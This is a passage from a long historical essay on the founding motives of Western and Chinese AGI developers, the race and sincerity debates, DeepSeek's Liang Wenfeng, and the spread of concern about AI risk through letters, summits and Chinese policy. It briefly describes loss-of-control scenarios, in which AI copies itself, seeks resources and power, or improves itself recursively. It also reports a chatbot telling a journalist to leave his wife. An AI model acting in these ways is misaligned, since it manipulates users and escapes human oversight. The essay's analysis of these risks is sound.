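A group more careful than Google could still make the world more dangerous by trying to build AGI, if the competition made everyone hurry. Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if Google builds it and a 20% chance if the newcomer does, and that each is equally likely to build it first. If nobody changes their behaviour, the newcomer's entry reduces the average risk from 40% to 30%. But if competition makes both less careful and adds 15 percentage points to each one's risk, the average is 45%, which is higher than if the newcomer had never entered.

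More generally, entering the race reduces the danger only if

*w* × *d* > *h*

where *w* is the newcomer's chance of winning, *d* is how much lower the risk would be with the newcomer than with the rival, and *h* is the risk that the extra hurry adds. In the example *w* × *d* is half of 20, or 10 points, which is less than 15. A newcomer with little chance of winning needs to be nearly certain that it is not speeding anyone up. On Musk's estimate of 2018, that OpenAI had no chance without a drastic change, any hurry at all would have made the project harmful.

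OpenAI's defenders would count another benefit, because a company can reduce risk without winning, by discovering safety methods that its rivals then use or by supporting better laws. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a group that refused to build such models would have learned less. This was also the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's grant, and it seems to be the best defence of the founders' decision. It still requires the benefits of the safety research to outweigh the harm from hurrying.

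Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry from the beginning. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's whole staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by at least $100,000 a year. Musk wanted to give the company "a high sense of urgency". In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might also do harm by publishing its research. If it could not compete with Google, it might be "making things worse", since Google could immediately copy any advance and use it on a larger scale. Readers of the emails on LessWrong have since argued that OpenAI "dramatically" intensified a race in which DeepMind had previously faced no real competition.

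That judgement is plausible, but nobody can know what would have happened without OpenAI. Google was already spending heavily. Sutskever noted in 2017 that it had used about a hundred times the usual amount of computing power to design a single image classifier. Karpathy thought that progress came mainly from computers and data, and that the central algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. If he was right, another company would probably have reached the same results before long, and OpenAI's founding may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years. Losing those years is much more serious if people would have used them for safety research.

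### The charge that it is marketing

Many critics doubt that the founders were ever afraid. Some say that talk of extinction is advertising, because a product that might destroy the world must be very powerful and therefore a good investment. Others say that it may lead lawmakers to require licences and inspections that large companies can afford but that would ruin small ones, protecting the large companies from competition. The American politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have both made versions of the charge.

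The dates are the best evidence against the claim that the founders' warnings were advertising. Legg described the danger in 2008, two years before DeepMind existed. Altman had no AI product to advertise when he published his essay in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch and more than seven years before ChatGPT. In May 2015 he wrote privately to Musk that his project would "aggressively support all regulation", with no obvious reason to expect that strangers would ever read it. Galef reports that in June Altman said he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research if he were President Obama.

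The heads of the companies with the most AI to sell also played down the fear of extinction, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they would have encouraged it. Mark Zuckerberg called such fears "hysterical", and the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia said that they were not worried. The journalist Cade Metz has reported that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI became more valuable. In late 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, he told an interviewer that he did not think humanity would go extinct.

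But a start-up has to win over donors and recruits before it has a product. Altman wrote his essay while Musk was giving millions of dollars to people who feared AI, and asked Musk to join his project three months later. Altman may have believed what he wrote and also noticed that Musk would like it. Musk told him that "the whole point" of OpenAI's launch announcement was to attract talented people. OpenAI paid its founding researchers $275,000 a year, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook, so a mission that attracted researchers saved it a lot of money. In 2018 Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool".

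Altman and Musk had also planned an open letter calling for AI regulation. In June 2015 Altman suggested publishing it only after their own project was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed. He may have thought that a working project would give the letter more weight. A cynic would say that people who propose rules for an industry they have already joined tend to choose rules that suit them.

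The early documents therefore make it unlikely that the founders invented the fear to sell their products. Fear may not have been their main motive, though, since ambition and a wish to do the most important thing in the world appear on nearly every page of the emails. Even if the founders were sincere in 2015, their fear may have been mistaken, and a company's warnings ten years later may not be sincere.

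### Builders without the motive

Much of Western AI developed without this fear of extinction. Google and Facebook did not say they were building AI to protect humanity from AI built by others. Google Brain began in 2011 as a project to find out what very large neural networks could do with Google's computers, and its work soon improved products such as speech recognition. Facebook opened its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, who wanted to make machines more intelligent and publish the results.

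LeCun has rejected the fear of extinction ever since, and is one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI companies spread that fear to get favourable rules. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that machines would always be subservient to people "unless we really mess something up". Bostrom's book is roughly about that exception, but Zuckerberg thought it far less likely than disasters from disease or violence.

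Reports suggest that Page accepted that machines might replace people and minded much less than Musk did. A reader's comment on *OpenAI email archives* quotes a New York Times account of their quarrel, in which Page describes a future where many kinds of intelligence compete for resources and the best one wins. Hans Moravec had held a similar view in the 1980s. A founder can therefore expect AGI and believe it may end humanity without being afraid of it.

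These builders had most of the resources. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. DeepMind had to rent 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go.

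## Why China's AI institutes and companies were founded, 2012 to 2023

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, went into modern AI for much the same reasons as Google and Facebook. In December 2012 it bid for a tiny company that Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students had set up in Toronto. The three had built a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google outbid Baidu, and the next month Baidu's founder, Robin Li, announced an Institute of Deep Learning, which he hoped would rank with American industrial laboratories like Bell Labs and Xerox PARC. He wanted better products and a place in the history of invention, and neither goal required him to have an opinion about superintelligence.

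In March 2015 Li interviewed Elon Musk and Bill Gates on stage at the Boao Forum, a large annual conference in southern China. Musk compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons, and Gates recommended Bostrom's book. So at least one leading Chinese founder knew of the danger before OpenAI existed, and it did not change his plans. That same month, Li proposed that the state support a national AI project called "China Brain". Some warnings had also reached ordinary Chinese readers. In June 2014 Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, reported Stephen Hawking's remark that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future, and added that people were developing AI while worrying that it would one day become master of the world.

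### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015 Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, who had earlier helped start Google Brain, told a conference in California that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might have to deal with crowding and pollution there in a few hundred years, but nobody had set foot on the planet, so there was nothing useful to do about it now.

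Ng's joke combines two claims, that the danger is very distant and that nobody can usefully work on it in advance. The second does not follow from the first. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that AI researchers were more like people who plan to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what anyone will breathe there. The people building AGI intend to succeed, and they may have to solve the problem before they do. Ng's view that the danger was distant was still an expert's guess, and many of his colleagues shared it in 2015.

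Ng's remark is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese attitude, because he worked mainly in California and had sat on the American AI profession's 2009 panel, which was sceptical of the same fears. But it shows that Baidu did not mind its chief scientist laughing at the subject in public.

Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba to sell goods online, also laughed at the idea when he debated AI with Musk at a conference in Shanghai in August 2019. Musk said that people underestimate how far a machine's intelligence might exceed their own. Ma answered that he was not a technical man and was not worried. He argued that humans had invented computers and could not invent anything cleverer than themselves. He thought competing with a computer at chess was as silly as racing a car on foot, and he looked forward to a 12-hour working week.

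Ma's argument is a cruder version of Arthur Samuel's and has the same weakness. Samuel's own checkers program beat him. A machine does not need wisdom to get out of control, so the weakness remains even if, as Ma more or less said, winning at a board game isn't wisdom. Neither Ma nor Ng claimed that AI would be dangerous and that good people should therefore build it first.

### What the state asked for in 2017

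The State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017, two months after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Its goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when the core industry should be worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The council's reasons were international competition, economic growth, better public services and national security. The scientists who wrote to Deng Xiaoping in 1986 had made similar arguments.

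General AI had a small place in the plan, which listed mathematical models of it among many research topics, including swarms, brain-inspired computing and teams of people and machines. It may have mattered more in practice. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* describes work at some 30 organisations under the plan and concludes that China sees this research as moving towards general AI. CSET uses "general AI" to mean software that can cope with new situations more independently, a much lower bar than matching humans at most intellectual tasks.

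The council also told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and to keep the development of AI "safe and controllable". China was to be able to assess and control the *anquan* of AI by 2025. The plan also called for research with other countries on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which seems to mean robots turning against their makers' purposes. This is the closest the plan comes to discussing loss of control, and it doesn't explain how that might happen.

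A state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), went into more detail in a 2018 white paper on AI *anquan*. According to DigiChina's *Translation*, the risks to cyberspace include flaws in networks and software, biased or doctored training data, and badly designed algorithms. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by CAICT and JD Explore Academy, begins by balancing AI's opportunities against its risks. It cites the Politburo's October 2018 study session on AI, where Xi Jinping asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

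A Chinese founder who read these documents would have learned that the state wanted to have powerful AI and to control it, and would have found no suggestion that the two aims might conflict.

### An academy and three start-ups

The science ministry and the Beijing city government supported the creation of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018. It was meant to do advanced research and to strengthen the city's AI industry, partly by training people who would go on to work elsewhere. Its backers wanted China to have more good researchers, and *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that people have called BAAI the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the military academy that trained many of China's leading generals in the 1920s. BAAI was not set up specifically to build AGI, although its researchers began work on very large language models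 two years later.

Zhipu's history is similar. A group at Tsinghua University that had built a database of scientific papers and their authors started the company in 2019. Its early business was organising knowledge for customers, and it turned to large language models only after OpenAI had shown what they could do. Its slogan, that machines should think like people, sounds like an aim of AGI, but the claim that it was always an AGI company is partly a story told in hindsight. The ambition was explicit by January 2026, when Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, which ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes.

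Yan Junjie left SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for face recognition, to start MiniMax at the end of 2021. MiniMax's slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", is about access, like Altman's early talk of "individual empowerment". But Altman paired that phrase in his emails with a promise to put safety first, and MiniMax's slogan comes with no such promise.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in March 2023. He had taken his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where Hans Moravec had predicted that robots would succeed humanity, and had worked with researchers at Google and Facebook. He had therefore spent years close to the American debate, and he came home wanting to build AGI. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says that DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI and that Moonshot's are AGI and globalisation. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese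 firms take AGI more seriously than most observers believe. He is plainly right about the stated goals, though a company can announce a goal because investors like it.

### Liang Wenfeng's curiosity

DeepSeek has the best-documented founding motive of these companies. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his money with High-Flyer, a fund that trades shares by computer. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", according to Fortune (2025), and the following month it named its new company DeepSeek. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), an interview with Liang for a Chinese business publication, appeared that same month. It was his first public interview in more than ten years in business, and it came out a week before Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

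"We're going to do AGI", Liang told Yu. When she asked why he had chosen research while other start-ups were building applications, he said he was driven by curiosity. He said he was most excited to find out whether human thought is essentially language, so that thinking is really forming sentences in one's head. If it is, a program that learns language well enough might become a general intelligence.

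Liang did not expect the research to make money. He compared it to OpenAI, whose early investors, he thought, "did it because they wanted it". That was true of some of them, but Musk and Open Philanthropy also gave money because AI worried them. Liang admired OpenAI and planned to reproduce its best model, but his account of the company left out the fear that had helped to create it.

Liang's motives overlapped with those of OpenAI's founders in one respect. He wanted to publish most of DeepSeek's results so that even small applications could use large models cheaply, "instead of monopolizing the technology in the hands of a few people and companies". Musk and Altman had also feared a monopoly, but because it might mean a permanent dictatorship, whereas Liang was talking about prices and access.

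Fortune suggests a more practical motive. Chinese regulators had been putting pressure on funds like High-Flyer, and according to Fortune the firm "pivoted" towards a technology the government favoured. Yu raised the suspicion that the fund was talking about AI to attract attention to its real business. Liang answered that the fund was no longer raising much money from the public.

High-Flyer's purchases support Liang's account better than that answer does. The firm set up an AI company in 2019 and built a computer with 1,100 graphics chips for about 200 million yuan. By 2021, well before ChatGPT made such purchases common, it was spending 1 billion yuan on a second computer with about 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Liang told Yu that a few chips would have been enough for trading. Pressure from regulators may have affected when he announced DeepSeek, but he had evidently been interested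 in AI for years.

China's state broadcaster was happy with Liang's story that he founded DeepSeek out of curiosity. CGTN (2025) presented the company to foreign audiences as a platform for long-term, fundamental research. Liang therefore had no political reason to hide this motive. The favorable coverage doesn't make his story false, since he had told it two years before DeepSeek became famous.

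Liang talked more about China in a second interview with the same publication, in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that China should contribute some of its own. "Our destination is AGI", he said, so DeepSeek had to study new model designs instead of copying Meta's. He said that money had never been the problem, but American bans on exports of advanced chips were. The same worry that China would fall behind had moved Jiang Xinsong and the 863 petitioners, but Liang cared about originality as much as strength.

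ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement mentions only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", not safety or what might be at stake for humanity. Yu's 2023 interview with Liang is better evidence than a one-line slogan, which has to leave out most things. It runs to several thousand words and covers his reasons for building AGI at length, but he raises no danger in it. Nobody asked him about any, which suggests that a Chinese business journalist did not think the subject worth asking about at the time.

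### What Liang told his investors

In May 2026 DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in its first round of outside investment, 40% of it from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Liang met the investors online for four hours, and the transcript, which leaked in July, is the closest thing in China to OpenAI's emails. The leaked Chinese text carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it, and it contains many obvious transcription errors. The host asked everyone not to pass on sensitive details, so Liang presumably expected some privacy, but he was also speaking to people who had just invested in his company.

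He said the first few dozen employees had acted out of "very great goodwill towards the world" and wanted to make something useful to people, and had not been thinking of profits or a stock-market listing. He described chatbots and sales to businesses as by-products of the work on AGI. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) gives the same order of priorities. This is a later account of the founding, but it agrees with what Liang said in 2023.

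Liang then described how he expected AGI to arrive. AI climbs a staircase, and every step uses the ones below it:

1. Language models came first.
2. Models then learned to reason by writing out their thoughts.
3. In 2026 they are learning to act as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer.
4. Next they must learn continually, as a new employee does in the first two months of a job. Nobody yet knows how to make them do it.
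5. A model that could do this could do everything people do, including developing its own next version.
6. Robots come last, because by then the models can design them.

The fifth step is recursive self-improvement, which Liang wants. He told an investor that he defined AGI, leaving robots aside, as a system that could build the next version of itself. DeepSeek already judges its models first by how much they help its own researchers, because Liang thinks helping them is the fastest route to AGI.

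Liang said that people call this stage a "singularity" out of habit, but he expected a long, gradual change rather than an explosion. An investor asked whether there was no critical point, then. Liang agreed, but said that progress would not be linear, because AI would speed up research on AI. These answers are compatible, since progress can accelerate without a sudden jump. But the acceleration he described is the mechanism in I. J. Good's argument, and Liang gave no reason why it should stay slow enough for people to keep up.

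ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. When Liang talked about risk, he meant the risk of failing to build AGI. He thought the greatest risk was that his staff might leave, and that if they stayed, he was certain to succeed sooner or later. He also talked a great deal about "restraint" (克制), by which he meant charging low prices, turning down projects that would distract from AGI, and not trying to become the next ByteDance. In an American essay on AI safety, the word would probably mean slowing down.

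His case for restraint amounts to a reply to the American founders, whether or not he meant it as one. If a company aims to collect 5% of the world's economic output by controlling AI, a rival content with 1% will undercut it and win, and another content with 0.1% will undercut that rival, until someone asks for too little to stay in business. Even 0.1% of world output is more than $100 billion a year, so nobody needs to ask for more. Liang said that OpenAI had at first believed it could monopolise the world, but that it would meet one challenger after another.

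If Liang is right, no company can hold the decisive lead that Altman and Musk feared, and it matters much less who builds AGI first. But price competition does not protect against an AI system that its makers cannot stop, and it may increase that danger by giving more people access to the same system. Ilya Sutskever concluded in 2016 that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI, but Liang told his investors that he would probably release even his strongest models because he saw no advantage in keeping them closed.

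Liang's silence about human extinction at the investors' meeting is weak evidence by itself, since a founder would not be expected to dwell on the subject there. Together with the interviews, it is stronger evidence. On three occasions over three years, Liang explained at length why he was building AGI, and none of the reasons he gave concerned preventing a catastrophe. He may still have private fears, but they do not seem to have been among his reasons for founding DeepSeek.

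### Scientists who saw a danger

Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who later led BAAI, was writing about superintelligence before any of these start-ups existed. In a 2015 article he argued that nothing fundamental prevents people from building a "superbrain" by copying the human brain, either physically or in a simulation. Electronic parts are faster than neurons, and machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them, though his forecasts for AGI have stayed close to 2045.

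Huang's mood was closer to Moravec's than to Bostrom's. He hoped a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people, and that humanity might merge into a "more magnificent" stage of evolution. But he admitted he might be too optimistic, and that it "remains to be seen" whether angels or devils would appear. He ended with his own classical Chinese translation of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done. Huang accepted most of the premises that frightened Altman in the same year, including that AI could improve itself, but he was mainly excited.

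Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, took almost the opposite view in the China Computer Federation's magazine in January 2018. He argued that mainstream research had never aimed at "strong AI", by which he meant machines with minds and intentions of their own. He thought this research would not produce such machines by accident, and that nobody knew how to build them. Even if it were possible, he wrote, researchers should not try, because machines with abilities beyond ours and wills of their own could threaten human survival.

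If people followed Zhou's advice, it would remove the danger at its source. The American founders would have answered that somebody else would build AGI regardless. Zhou had less need to worry about that, because he thought no one knew how to build it. This is also the weakest part of his case, since researchers may not know which line of work leads to strong AI until they have followed it. Huang, who replied in the next issue of the magazine, had already described one possible route in a 2015 article, which was to copy the brain. Zhou's laboratory could follow his advice without changing its work, and it went on studying machine learning methods for particular kinds of problem.

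The *Beijing AI Principles* of May 2019 are the clearest case of an institution adopting this sort of concern. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics, led the drafting. BAAI issued them with Peking University, Tsinghua and other bodies, including an industry alliance with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members. Most of the 15 principles concern fairness, privacy, jobs and reliability. One is to continue research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, and another is to cooperate to avoid a "malicious AI race".

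Zeng therefore got China's biggest internet companies to endorse, at least indirectly, a sentence about superintelligence. A few weeks later, a committee under the science ministry published national principles that also called for research into the risks of more advanced future AI. But neither document was binding. BAAI was soon competing to build the largest language model in the world, and it had no rule like the one in OpenAI's charter about giving way to a safer rival.

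Huang returned to the subject in 2021 with Gao Wen and five other co-authors in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that humanity might face major *anquan* risks in the age of AGI. They identified three sources of danger: people cannot interpret what the models are doing, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine might develop a consciousness of its own that nobody could control. They proposed assessing an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They also suggested making models easier to interpret, setting technical standards, placing strict limits on an AGI's basic values, and choosing its motives in advance, which Bostrom had called "motivation selection".

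The paper gives a clear warning but a muddled research plan, as *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* shows in detail. In one passage it calls for AGI to develop a consciousness similar to a human's, although elsewhere it says consciousness makes AGI escape control. It recommends giving AGI human values by artificial evolution, in which programs compete and the best survive. In the next paragraph it calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only a complete copy of a human brain would work. Nobody was close to making one, so the paper's main defence depended on a technology at least as far off as the danger.

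The paper went online on 1 June 2021. In the same week BAAI, with Huang by then its president, presented Wudao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Amodei's group was building large models too, but claimed that its work on safety required them. Huang does not seem to have made that argument. In 2025 he told an interviewer that one should not blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He has also said that people should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but he doubted that they would, and BAAI's own safety research stayed small.

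Zhang Bo of Tsinghua worried about control for a different reason. He divides AI into three generations. The first followed rules written by people and was rigid. The second learns from data and is unpredictable, easy to fool and hard to explain. He wants a third that combines the two and is safe because it has knowledge as well as data. Before ChatGPT, he regarded the second generation's faults as an immediate problem, pointing to biased algorithms and fraud with faked voices and faces.

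But Zhang also believes that better engineering cannot solve the whole problem. He has said that people who want intelligent machines cannot make them obey completely, and must allow them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". His view contradicts the 2017 plan's assumption that AI can be both very capable and fully controllable, and resembles Norbert Wiener's point that a machine that learns will do things its makers did not choose. Zhang has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict them.

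Zhang mostly recommends the precautions a careful engineer would take. He wants laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse. To prevent accidents, he wants AI systems tested thoroughly and supervised from research through to use, with measures prepared in advance for failures. Of all these scientists, he has the closest connection to an AI safety company. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for protecting AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in safety as well as a long record of caring about it. RealAI's customers pay for help with the unreliable systems they already have. Zhang was referring to this unreliability when he said in 2022 that loss of control had already happened.

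## How concern spread in both countries, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year Zhang Bo said that people had already lost control of machines. By January more than 100 million people were using it, and in February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife, as Murray (2023) recounts. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Before ChatGPT, people had usually come to worry about superintelligence by reading a long book or joining a mailing list. Now anyone could open a web page and talk to a machine that wrote fluently about almost anything. Sheehan finds that discussion of AI safety also picked up quickly in China in the first half of 2023.

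### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that made ChatGPT possible. Neither came to fear extinction through Yudkowsky's essays or the transhumanists' conferences, and neither had founded a company to build AGI before somebody worse did. In the spring of 2023, Hinton left Google to speak more freely. "These things are getting smarter than us", he said, according to AIwire (2023).

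Shane Legg recalled that Hinton and Bengio had thought his forecast for 2028 "pretty crazy" until 2023. Omohundro and Bostrom had published their arguments about machines' goals years earlier, but the models were new evidence, and from them Hinton and Bengio apparently concluded that human-level AI was much closer than they had assumed. Until then they seem to have been calm because they thought it was far off, which is the reason Chan gives for the calm of Chinese founders.

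Hinton gave up a job at Google to give this warning, so it is hard to dismiss as advertising. But his expertise does not prove him right. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for the same work, saw the same models and remained unconvinced.

### A letter and a statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico conference in 2015, published an open letter about what it called an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted OpenAI's own remark that independent review might become important "at some point", and added, "That point is now." It asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could check, and said governments should make the laboratories stop if they would not do so themselves.

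More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported its launch, and the total later reached 31,810. The best-known company heads among the early signatories were Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators. But a pause depended on the agreement of the leading companies, and Mollman (2023) reported that Google's chief executive would not commit to one. Huang Tiejun of BAAI, who had signed, claimed in 2025 that the letter was the reason GPT-5 had still not appeared. This is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

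Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no estimate of the risk and no specific request, so the head of an AI company could sign it and continue training models.

More than 370 people, including three Chinese experts, had signed the statement when it launched, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The longer list on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes all three founders of DeepMind, six founders of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the American profession's sceptical panel in 2009.

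| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of Western companies | Elon Musk (Tesla), Emad Mostaque (Stability AI) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI), Mostaque |
| Academics in mainland China | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi and others | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, Zhang Jianyi, Cai Hengjin |
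| Heads of leading Chinese AI developers | None known | None known |

The signatory on the second list who came closest to being a Chinese company head was Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who had become a dean at Tsinghua. One employee of SenseTime and one of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also signed. A missing signature is weak evidence that a founder was unconcerned, because the organisers of both appeals were American and may never have approached most Chinese founders.

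The day after the pause letter came out, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, wrote on social media that failing to develop such models would be the biggest security risk (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*). Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat a similar old Party phrase, "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". A founder who takes this view can care a great deal about *anquan* and still see a pause as a danger to it.

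Not everyone who signed did so out of a fear of extinction. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* gives the reasons of several signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong. One believed people had only "a couple of years" before AI outgrew them, and wanted to use the time to coach it to be good. Another worried about jobs and wanted big companies to coordinate their work. An engineering dean at the University of Hong Kong talked about homework and assignments.

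Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance surveyed 566 people across China online about the proposal. In *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), about 33% favoured a pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect. But 91% wanted mandatory rules on ethics and safety for every large model used in social services, as did 81% of those who worked on such models. The sample was not representative, and Zeng had signed the letter. Still, the respondents' preference for rules over a halt is close to the position Chinese officials later took.

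### Professors and officials

In the West, concern spread from founders and their donors to the rest of the profession, and then to the public and governments. In China, senior academics raised it with the state, and most company heads joined in later or not at all.

The difference partly reflects the Chinese government's habit of consulting academics. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that university presidents are generally Party officials. Tsinghua in particular has both close ties to the government and long-standing partnerships abroad.

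Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, could advise the government directly as chair of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. In September 2021 the committee published a set of ethical norms, one of which was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that contained almost the same words. Similar wording doesn't prove that the committee influenced the initiative, especially since China's leaders had long asked for AI to be "controllable", but the newer phrase is more explicit that humans should do the controlling.

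Andrew Yao had mentioned AI safety in talks since about 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Few Western founders have been so blunt. Yao could do so at little risk because he was China's most respected computer scientist and Xi had recently praised his scientific work in a public letter.

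Zeng worked mostly through international bodies. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed both of that year's appeals, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute is now called. Zeng also sits on a national committee that helps shape Chinese AI policy, so he could pass ideas between Chinese policymakers and international bodies.

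Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists first met near Oxford in October 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. At the first meeting they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence published the statement in Chinese and English in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

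Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who runs a security research centre at Tsinghua, joined the scientists among the signatories from the Beijing meeting onwards, according to the list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

These scientists had ties to the West. Yao had spent thirty years at American universities, and Singer and colleagues treat the spread of AI safety in China partly as foreign ideas being adopted in a different political system. But some Chinese scientists had been worried for years before the two appeals, so foreign contacts seem mainly to have given a small existing group more standing at home. In the West, the fear similarly became more respectable once Hinton and Bengio, the field's most famous professors, shared it.

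### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the war. It focused the summit on major risks from the most advanced systems and invited China despite objections. Beijing sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology who had been an AI researcher. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

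Signing committed China to nothing new. Chinese officials had often complained that other countries might shut them out of international rule-making, so they had a good reason to attend whatever their views on extinction. The summit probably mattered more for what followed. Britain and the United States used it to announce AI safety institutes, which would be government bodies that tested advanced models. Chinese experts began to argue that China should have one too. Bengio went on to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, with Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among its senior advisers and Zeng on its expert panel.

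At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers promised to write safety frameworks that set risk thresholds and to take protective measures when a model reached them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, signed in Paris the following February. Meanwhile, an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry drew up a Chinese set of commitments, which 17 companies signed, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek.

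Liang Wenfeng's company made a public promise about safety, although he never gave safety as a reason for founding it. But the company signed the promise through an alliance close to the state, and a Chinese company has reasons to sign whether or not its founder is worried. Sheehan found in 2024 that university groups produced most of China's research on the safety of advanced AI and that leading companies published relatively little. American companies published much more.

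### What the regulator wrote

The clearest sign that these ideas had reached the bureaucracy is China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which came out in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator. According to a syndicated report on NDTV, the framework says nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

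This scenario goes well beyond the 2017 plan's unexplained mention of "robot alienation". It combines Zhang Bo's fear of machine consciousness with Omohundro's idea that a machine might seek resources and power. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on consciousness, so the drafters may have added a condition that the danger doesn't require.

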